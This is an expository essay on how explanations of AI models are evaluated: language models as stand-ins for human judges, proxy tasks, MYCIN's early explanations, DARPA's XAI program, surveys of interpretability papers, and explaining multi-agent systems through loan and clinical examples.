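Twenty-eight student volunteers took the test on 50 of the original questions, with GPT-4's explanations. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

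Hong and Roth altered the questions in seven ways. Three language models each wrote a set of new questions freely, and the other four sets came from specific kinds of edit. The table covers only GPT-4's explanations, and the judges' gains are averages calculated from the paper's figures.

| Change to the question | Example | People's accuracy, without → with | Weaker judge's gain | Stronger judge's gain |
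|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free rewriting (three sets) | | 53% → 53% | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Different assumption | "If there were no king of France but a president instead..." | 36% → 40% | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Added fact | "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger..." | 76% → 82% | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Replaced word | "car" becomes "sports car" | 76% → 80% | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Different quantity | "all birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% → 84% | 0.28 | 0.22 |

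Added facts gave people their largest gain and both judges their smallest. People made only 100 predictions for each of the seven sets, and a few of the paper's figures for the judges are inconsistent, so the exact order of the gains is unreliable. But a researcher with only the judges' results could not have worked out where explanations would help people.

The scoring accounts for part of the difference between judges and people. Judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to choose yes or no. Explanations mostly made the judges guess more often. For example, when GPT-4 had written both the chains of thought and the altered questions, the weaker judge guessed on 57% of questions without explanations and 91% with them. Its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84% to 88%. If we count each declined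 question as half right, as a coin toss would be on average, the judges' average gains fall to about 0.15 and 0.08, still several times people's gain of 0.02.

Judges and people also often disagreed about individual questions. The weaker judge made the same prediction as people about 60% of the time, with or without explanations, and the stronger judge about 57%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

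Explanations made both judges 20 to 30 percentage points less likely to predict that GPT-4 would repeat its first answer when that answer was wrong and a language model had written the new question. With the other four kinds of question, the drop was at most 15 points. Some participants wrote that they had also tended to predict a repeat, but Hong and Roth measured the frequency of this tendency only in the judges, so we don't know whether explanations weaken it in people.

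The participants' notes suggest that explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly concluded that the model would answer that police work is dangerous.

People's confidence may have grown partly through practice, since they went through the questions without explanations first. But *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) also found that an explanation's format affected how predictable people thought a system was without affecting how well they predicted it. A researcher who used only language models could easily miss this effect.

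### Why a stronger reader gains less

The stronger judge had less room to improve with explanations. On questions with added facts, it was right 63% of the time before seeing any, compared with 41% for the weaker judge. This fits Guo and colleagues' argument that a reader who already makes full use of the available information gains nothing from an explanation of it.

By that logic, people should have gained more than the stronger judge, because they started lower. If we again count declined questions as half right, people started at 61% on GPT-4's answers and the judge started at about 72%. But people gained less, so the gain must also depend on how well a reader can use an explanation. A weak language model may use one in ways that a person doesn't.

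A score measured with one reader may not hold for another. This applies to the Normalized Simulatability Gain, which Mayne and colleagues measured with language models as predictors, and to the readability scores in *Agentic-imodels*. When an agent will use the explanation itself, however, it isn't standing in for a person, and researchers should test that agent directly.

### Large differences carry over better than small ones

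A stand-in could still be useful if it ranked explanations in the same order as people, even if its scores were different. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, tested this before researchers commonly used language models as participants. They trained ordinary machine learning models, which they called agents, on the information a participant would see. In one task, the agent had to predict whether a model's output would rise if a certain input increased. The researchers gave the same task to 20 people for each kind of explanation. The table shows the accuracy of agents trained on 1,000 examples.

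| Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Generalized additive model | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% |

LIME was best by a wide margin for both agents and people. The other three conditions differed little, and their order for people was the reverse of their order for agents. Chen, Johnson and colleagues warn that small differences between conditions may not carry over from agents to people. They recommend using the agents to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace them.

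Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, state a condition under which the order is safe. Let μ(i) be people's average score with explanation i, and let ε(i) be how far the language model's average is above or below it. The language model ranks explanations i and j correctly whenever

|ε(i) − ε(j)| < |μ(i) − μ(j)|

A language model can score higher than people and still show which kind of explanation helps them more, as long as the difference is the same for each kind. In one study that Kenny and colleagues reuse, people learned to judge blood alcohol levels and reached 63.6% accuracy with counterfactual explanations and 61.4% with causal ones, a gap of 2.2 points. A model that scored 10 points higher than people with both kinds would preserve that order. A model that scored 10 points higher with counterfactual explanations and 13 points higher with causal ones would reverse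 it, because the extra 3 points exceed the 2.2-point gap.

Kenny and colleagues ran 14 language models through adaptations of five human studies and found that the models' rankings tended to agree with people's. The evidence of agreement was weaker for a study in which 70 healthcare professionals had used three kinds of explanation display to improve a model. Twelve of the 14 language models produced rankings that correlated positively with the professionals', but the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero for only five. A positive correlation is also weak evidence here, because half of the possible orders of three displays would produce one.

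Small differences between explanations seem to be normal, which is a serious problem for this method. In Haag's meta-analysis, the average benefit of explanations was tiny and did not differ significantly between types of explanation. A language model could rank two sensible explanations correctly only if its errors were extremely consistent.

The result also depends on what researchers measure. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated another human study with seven language models, all now old. The best two reproduced six of its nine statistical conclusions. The models did best on prediction and worst on confidence. This weakness matters because explanations raised people's confidence considerably in Hong and Roth's study.

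### Readers that bypass the explanation

A language model can also do well on these tests while hardly using the explanations. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, including one that infers people's occupations from short biographies. For "dentist", one method's explanation listed words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another's listed "scholarship" and "professor". The language model's average score was 0.712 with either method.

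Poché and colleagues suspect that the language models mostly classified the texts themselves and used their own labels as predictions of the classifier's. Explanations only slightly improved the predictions of three of the four models, and these three agreed with one another on about 85% of predictions. Additional automated readers may therefore just make predictions in the same way.

An earlier test, *ConSim* (2025), replaces class names with labels such as "Class 1" to try to block the shortcut. To see whether this works, Poché and colleagues wrote an explanation that revealed only which name belonged to which label, and nothing about how the classifier worked. It beat all the real methods they compared it with. They recommend including such a baseline and using more cases where the classifier is wrong, since a reader can't predict those just by getting the right answer.

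People can take this shortcut too. A doctor asked to predict a diagnostic model's output might make her own diagnosis instead. But language models and people differ in what they can answer unaided. Most participants in Palod and colleagues' study could not solve the engineering exam questions, whereas a capable model might solve them without the explanation.

A language model may also be less sensitive to style than a person. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) reports that rewriting attributions as fluent prose barely helped a language model predict another model's answers. This is reassuring for measuring the information in an explanation, but less so for predicting how people will react, because the people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment became more confident when explanations were merely longer.

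### Tests that replace the decision as well

Researchers used substitutes for human readers long before they had language models, most commonly faithfulness scores, which are computed without a reader. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) compared these scores with the results of experiments in which 1,150 people used attributions to predict the outputs of image classifiers. The experiments covered a biased classifier, one whose task was too hard for untrained people, and one whose mistakes people had to understand. The faithfulness scores did not predict which attribution methods would help people, and how much a method helped varied widely between the three cases.

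In these experiments, people still predicted a model's output rather than making their own decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) showed how much this difference can matter. Participants saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI's explanation was either a set of photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognized. One group predicted the AI's decision, and another made their own judgments about the meals with the AI's advice.

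| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's decision | 64% | 64% |
| People who trusted this version more after predicting | 58% | 42% |
| Correct judgments of meals when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| People who trusted this version more after judging meals | 35% | 65% |

The prediction task did not reveal a difference of 15 percentage points in how often people caught the AI's errors. Asking people which version they trusted would have been worse, because those who made real decisions preferred the version with which they caught fewer errors. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues think the prediction task forced people to study the explanations, which they could ignore when judging meals.

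A test in which one language model predicts another's outputs replaces the person with a language model and the person's actual task with prediction. Even if the first model's predictions perfectly matched people's, the result might not apply to a loan officer who has a decision to make and little time for explanations.

### Reading on a person's behalf

Suppose an agent now reads the refused applicant's attributions for the loan officer and writes, "The missed payment was the main reason for the refusal." This fairly summarizes her scores relative to the average applicant, but it doesn't mention that comparison, and the officer might not realize that a raise alone would have got her the loan.

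The agent's summary is itself an explanation, so it needs checking too. If the original explanation is sound in 90% of cases, the summary preserves what matters in 90%, and the two kinds of failure are independent, the officer gets a sound explanation only 81% of the time. An agent that reruns the model with a different income could do better, because it might catch faults in the original explanation instead of passing them on.

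To be responsible for the refusal, the officer should know which facts it depended on, so that he can compare them with the applicant's file, and roughly what would have changed the result. He also needs to know what the agent did not check, and to have the time and authority to overrule it. He doesn't need to know how to calculate a Shapley value. If he can tell the applicant only that the agent found no problem, he has delegated the decision as well as the reading of the explanation.

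Research on AI advice gives some reason to doubt that officers would check the summaries. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people relied heavily on language models' advice from the first trial, at a rate of 83% in one experiment. They adjusted to how reliable the advice was when they were told the correct answers, but loan officers seldom get that feedback. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people answering medical questions checked facts significantly less when they had access to AI. An officer with a fluent summary may be just as disinclined to open the original explanation, though neither result is about summaries of explanations.

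Developers can automate some of the checking. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) proposes a way to verify agents' explanations and scores their faithfulness by testing whether another language model can use them to predict the explained model's outputs. This test can show that an explanation contains the right information, but not that the officer would understand it.

In *SimXAI* (2026), people question an AI agent about another model's decisions, which is closer to the officer's situation. To measure what officers lose by delegating, researchers could give some officers the agent's summary and others the original explanation, and include some wrong summaries. They could then compare how often each group correctly predicts the model's decisions on altered applications and how often it catches a bad refusal.

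In daily use, the lender could have officers compare a random sample of summaries with the original explanations and with new runs of the model. If 5% of summaries were seriously wrong, checking 59 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The sample has to be random because officers who checked only the summaries that looked odd would miss wrong summaries that looked plausible.

### A study that could justify the substitution

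Suppose the lender wants to use a language model to choose between ways of explaining its credit model. It could first give loan officers and the language model the same old applications, including some that the lender is known to have refused by mistake, and ask both which refusals to overturn. Both would see several kinds of explanation, but some applications would come with no explanation and others with one taken from a different applicant's file. The officers and the language model would have the same choices, and either both or neither could decline to answer.

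The lender should settle on the language model and its instructions before looking at the officers' results, and use applications that the language model can't have seen in training. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots, simulated users ranked chatbots once after reading real people's conversations and once after holding their own. If officers can question an agent about a refusal, the lender could likewise test both whether the language model asks the same questions as the officers and whether it draws the same conclusions from the answers.

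The lender would then compare every pair of explanation types. Suppose the difference in the language model's accuracy is always within 8 percentage points of the difference in the officers' accuracy. If the language model later does 12 points better with one new format than with another, officers should do at least 4 points better with it. A 5-point difference in the language model's accuracy would not show which format was better for officers. The lender should confirm the 8-point margin on formats that were not used to set it, and allow for chance by checking how well the results of one half of the officers predict those of the other half.

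The language model should also do worse when it gets another applicant's explanation. If it doesn't, it probably isn't using the explanations, even if its scores closely match the officers'. The lender should compare how often the officers and the model accept right refusals and how often they accept wrong ones, as well as their overall accuracy.

Passing this study would justify the substitution only for similar decisions, officers and explanations, and only for that language model. After upgrading the model, the lender would need to repeat at least a small part of the study with people. It could meanwhile use the language model to discard formats that are clearly worse, and have its officers compare only the few that remain.

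## Why researchers still call the field early

A lender that wanted to run such a study would have to design most of it from scratch, because there is no standard test of whether an explanation works. Moshkovitz and colleagues still list the definition of an explanation among the field's open problems. These questions remain open even though researchers were building programs that explained their advice to doctors in the 1970s. Those researchers soon found that a true account of a program's reasoning could leave out the reason a reader wanted.

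### MYCIN's answers

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN to help doctors identify bacteria and choose antibiotics. It was an *expert system*, a program that applies if-then rules supplied by specialists, and it asked the doctor for facts as it needed them.

Whenever MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, first published in 1977, gives an example in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught an infection in hospital. If the doctor types WHY, MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It then lists what it has already established, such as the organism's rod shape, and prints the rule it is trying to apply. A second WHY gives the higher-level reason, which is that MYCIN needs the category to identify the organism. The doctor can also type HOW to see the basis for a conclusion.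 If the doctor asks how MYCIN established the result of a staining test, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor answered.

These answers came from a record called the history tree. It contained every goal MYCIN had pursued, the rules it had tried for each one, and why any of them had failed. The answers were faithful because MYCIN printed the rules it had used.

Clancey's 1983 article *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes why printouts of MYCIN's reasoning were not enough for students. He had worked on GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and can blacken the permanent teeth, but the rule doesn't include this reason, so a student could not learn it from any printout.

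Students could not learn a sensible strategy from MYCIN. If a student asked why MYCIN had brought up alcoholism before steroids, the true answer might be that someone had entered the alcoholism rule first. Doctors often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct. Clancey concluded that GUIDON was of doubtful value for teaching without a "crisp characterization" of what an explanation should convey.

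The loan rule has the same gap. The applicant can see that a missed payment counts against her as much as having 15,000 less in income, but the rule doesn't show why.

Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls puzzling over the tetracycline rule as early as 1975. In the 1970s, he and his colleagues thought the background to a rule could document why it was correct. By 1993, he saw this background as a rationale written after the fact, which helps later readers to understand why someone wrote the rule and to improve it.

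### A second start in 2016

Expert systems were expensive to build and often failed on cases their authors had not foreseen. Machine learning replaced them in most uses because it worked better, but the new models had no rules that people could read.

In August 2016, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, briefed researchers on a program to explain machine learning models. The explanations were meant to let people who depend on a system's decisions say "I know when to trust you" and "I know why you erred". They were also supposed to show how the system would behave in future and, "perhaps", how to correct its mistakes. Better decisions, prediction and correction were all goals from the start, and the briefing did not rank them.

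DARPA's explainable AI program ran from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* divides the work into explainable models, interfaces and the psychology of explanation. Eleven teams worked on the models and interfaces, and a twelfth worked on the psychology. Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists his work for the twelfth team, which he did more than 40 years after joining the MYCIN project. DARPA had hoped this team would produce a computational model of explanation, but it produced only descriptive ones.

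In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) quote an earlier survey that found a "long, continuous history of work on explanation" for newcomers to draw on. They say it is generally agreed that better explanations can improve people's decisions. Haag's later meta-analysis found an average improvement of less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

DARPA first planned to test the teams' systems on common problems, but then let the teams work on a wider range. Evaluators at the Naval Research Laboratory instead scored the design of each team's user studies. This probably led to better studies, but left no common standard for comparing the explanations themselves.

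About 12,700 people took part in the studies. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation by the program's manager, Turek, reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only on tasks that were difficult enough, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Guo and colleagues' later reanalysis supports the first finding, and the apartment experiments support the second.

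Turek also reports that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, which is harder to reconcile with the later experiments in which explanations made people accept more wrong advice. Both results could be right for different tasks, but they are hard to compare because Turek gives no figures for the first and the teams used different tasks and measures.

### What 617 papers set out to do

To find out what researchers have worked on since, Moshkovitz and colleagues searched the abstracts of papers from three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the papers that were mainly about explaining models. This left 617 papers, which they date to 2023 and 2024. They used the same model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do, but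 not to assess whether the work was sound.

One review of the field's papers found that 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution. Only 11% formally defined what they meant by interpretability or explainability, and 11% included a user study, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. About 20% emphasized theory, but the theory usually concerned side issues.

To check the language model, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 70% to 96%. Errors matter most for the small percentages. If the language model were wrong 12% of the time, whether the right answer was yes or no, it would count 12% of papers as having user studies even if none did. At the same error rate, the true share of papers with new methods would be about 86%. The language model probably makes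 fewer mistakes on a question as simple as whether a paper has a user study, but such errors would make the imbalance between new methods and user studies look smaller than it is.

The imbalance also appears elsewhere. At a 2025 computer vision conference, 77% of the relevant papers proposed new methods and 19% had user studies. At one on language processing, the figures were 66% and 20%. Moshkovitz and colleagues did not count papers from human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common. About half of the papers at the three main conferences claimed to be about models that are interpretable by construction, so the new methods aren't all post-hoc.

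From the percentages for each conference, we can estimate how many papers it contributed and compare one year with the next. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of the computations inside networks.

| Conference | Papers | Mainly about mechanistic interpretability | With a formal definition | With a user study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2023 → 2024 | 114 → 126 | 18% → 23% | 7% → 7% | 11% → 11% |
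| ICML, 2023 → 2024 | 38 → 81 | 8% → 17% | 16% → 10% | 11% → 9% |
| ICLR, 2024 → 2025 | 92 → 163 | 20% → 30% | 14% → 11% | 11% → 11% |

The total rose by about half, from 244 papers to 370, although the conferences also grew. Researchers moved quickly to a new topic, but they tested explanations on people about as rarely as before.

### Satisfied users who cannot check

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that involved explanations. They set aside nine further responses from people who had used only interpretable models.

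Fifteen of the 34 (44.1%) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same number had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. Thirteen (38.2%) had trouble fitting explanations into their work. Yet 26 (76.5%) said the explanations had helped moderately or significantly, and only one said they hadn't helped at all. So at least seven people found explanations helpful without knowing how to check their quality.

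Using an unverified explanation may be reasonable for some purposes. About half of the respondents wanted to debug or improve a model, and a developer misled by a false explanation may lose only an afternoon. But 58.8% wanted to enhance trust, and a false explanation can increase trust as much as a true one.

People who found explanations useful may also have been more likely to answer the survey. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand, as Kaur and colleagues found. Of the 34, 24 worked at universities and only three mentioned complying with regulations, so we can learn little from the survey about lenders or hospitals.

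All nine people who had used only interpretable models found them at least moderately helpful, but three of them did not know how to check the quality of their explanations. Perhaps those three knew that the explanations matched the models but not whether the explanations would help anyone.

### No shared measures and few repeated studies

In spring 2025, researchers met at Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science seminars, to design experiments that others could reuse. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) summarizes the talks. Stumpf argued that many studies never test explanations on people, and that the field has no consistent measures for the studies that do. Timo Speith had reviewed 160 publications and found nearly 250 properties for evaluating explanations, often with overlapping meanings or different names for the same thing.

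Nava Tintarev reported that researchers have rarely repeated one another's studies. This is a serious gap when effects are as small as those Haag found, because a second team needs to confirm any striking result.

The participants did not even agree on what an explanation is. The seminar's working definition of fidelity requires an explanation to reflect how the model reached its decision. Peter Clark, of the Allen Institute for AI, instead defined an explanation as a well-founded argument for why a conclusion is valid, which need not describe what the model did. A sound argument for refusing the loan applicant would meet Clark's definition even if the model had refused the applicant for other reasons.

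In one of the seminar's study designs, nurses decide which patient gets a free intensive care bed. They choose alone, then see a model's ranking, and some also see one of two kinds of explanation. The model is right in 80% of cases, and the researchers record separately how often nurses reject good advice and how often they accept bad advice. However, the design has no placebo explanation.

### Definitions first or methods first

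Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to prioritize definitions and evaluation over new methods, though not to stop developing methods. They want researchers to state what each paper explains and to whom, make claims that an experiment could refute, and test explanations with the people who will use them. Researchers could use a measure that takes less work, such as stability, once they had shown that it predicts how well people do a particular task. The group's criticism isn't aimed at research on model internals that mainly seeks scientific understanding.

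They also set out the case against this order. Many existing methods may be too flawed to be worth building foundations on, and a new method can be useful years before anyone has a theory of it. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, developed this way. Researchers found designs that worked, and the theory is still incomplete.

Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see their methods worked. Networks made better predictions on shared benchmarks such as ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, and anyone could verify the scores. Explanation research has no such signal of progress, so Moshkovitz and colleagues expect more methods to add to the confusion. They list an "ImageNet" for explanations among the open problems.

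This reply fits the history of feature attribution well. Krishna and colleagues interviewed practitioners and found that they had no agreed way to choose between attribution methods when these conflicted. The reply is less convincing for the tools that researchers can now score with *AuditBench* and CHIVE. Both tests showed that some tools didn't help, and neither needed a general definition of explanation to do so, though each covers only a narrow task.

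Definitions also don't guarantee that explanations will be useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues praise counterfactual explanations for their precise objective, but even these can involve changes that nobody can make. Clancey learned what MYCIN's explanations lacked by trying to teach students with them, not by starting from a definition.

Researchers who want to improve explanations, rather than replace them with certification, could start by building a method, provided they test its explanations on the intended readers before building the next one. If only about one paper in ten includes any user study, few researchers do this testing.

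### Explaining a chain of steps

Some of the field's problems really are new. LIME and SHAP explain a single output, but an agent gets its result through a series of steps. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write such a run as

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

where s is the agent's state at each step, a is its action, such as a database query, and o is what it observes as a result. Whether the agent succeeds depends on the whole sequence.

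Suppose a lender uses four agents. One reads the applicant's bank statements, another fills in her file, a third applies the loan rule and a fourth writes to her. The first agent mistakes an on-time payment for a missed one. The third correctly calculates a score of 3, and an attribution relative to the average applicant correctly assigns −3 to the missed payment. This explanation is faithful to the scoring step, but it doesn't show that she was denied the loan because of a mistake two steps earlier.

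Chaduvula and colleagues compared attributions with an analysis of agents' logs. On an ordinary classification task, the attributions ranked features consistently (a rank correlation of 0.86). For the agents, whose tasks included airline customer service, a language model read the log of each run without knowing whether the run had succeeded, and marked which requirements the agent had violated, such as using tools correctly. Agents lost track of the state of the task 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones, and the researchers report that this fault reduced the probability of success by 49%. Attributions could show which faults tended to accompany failure, but not which fault had occurred in a particular run.

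The 49% may not be a causal effect, because a hard task could both confuse an agent and make it fail. Reading a log also, unsurprisingly, reveals more about one run than a method designed for single predictions does. It would be more informative to test whether developers repair agents better with these diagnoses than with only the raw logs.

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, discuss systems in which several agents divide up the work and share a memory, so an early error can spread through every task that depends on it. Interest in such systems is very recent. Zhu and colleagues note that few people searched Google for "agentic AI" before April 2024, and that searches had peaked by July 2025.

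*Accountable Deployment of Agentic AI Demands Layered, System-Level Interpretability* (2026), a position paper from the same group, describes a case involving palliative care referrals. Monitoring shows that the system's behavior has drifted. The cause lies in how the system weights its memory and how one component passes work to another, so explaining any single output would not reveal it. The group proposes five layers of analysis at each of five stages of deployment, with light monitoring most of the time and deeper analysis when the risk is higher. One case can't show how often this approach would find the cause of a failure, and the group calls for shared benchmarks of such failures.

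The loan officer would need to trace the missed payment through the agent's log, much as a doctor could use MYCIN's history tree to trace a fact back to the question where someone had entered it. But MYCIN's record included the rules that had produced each conclusion, whereas an agent's log contains its actions and perhaps its stated reasons, which can omit what influenced it. The officer could find the step where the agent misread the payment as missed without learning why it did so.

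### Which parts are young

Explanation research is still young in areas where its readers and subjects are new. Researchers have had little time to agree on tests for systems of several agents, or for natural-language autoencoders, which appeared only in 2026. Disagreement is normal at this stage, and some of it should fade as people gain experience.

The slow progress on attributions for tabular data is harder to excuse. LIME dates from 2016, and lenders already had loan officers, old applications and known outcomes to test it with. Ten years later, many practitioners still choose a method because it is popular or easy to use, and standard tests of faithfulness can rank the same methods in opposite orders. More time alone seems unlikely to solve this. Researchers do seem to have worked in the wrong order here, producing many methods before they had a way to tell which ones worked.

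Between the two rounds of conferences, the number of papers with user studies rose from about 27 to 39, slightly less than in proportion to the total, and the number with formal definitions also failed to keep pace. If the field were merely young, we would expect both to become more common as it grew, though one year is too short to establish a trend. A language model did most of the counting, so it would be easy to repeat the count for the 2026 conferences, with a much larger sample of answers checked by hand.
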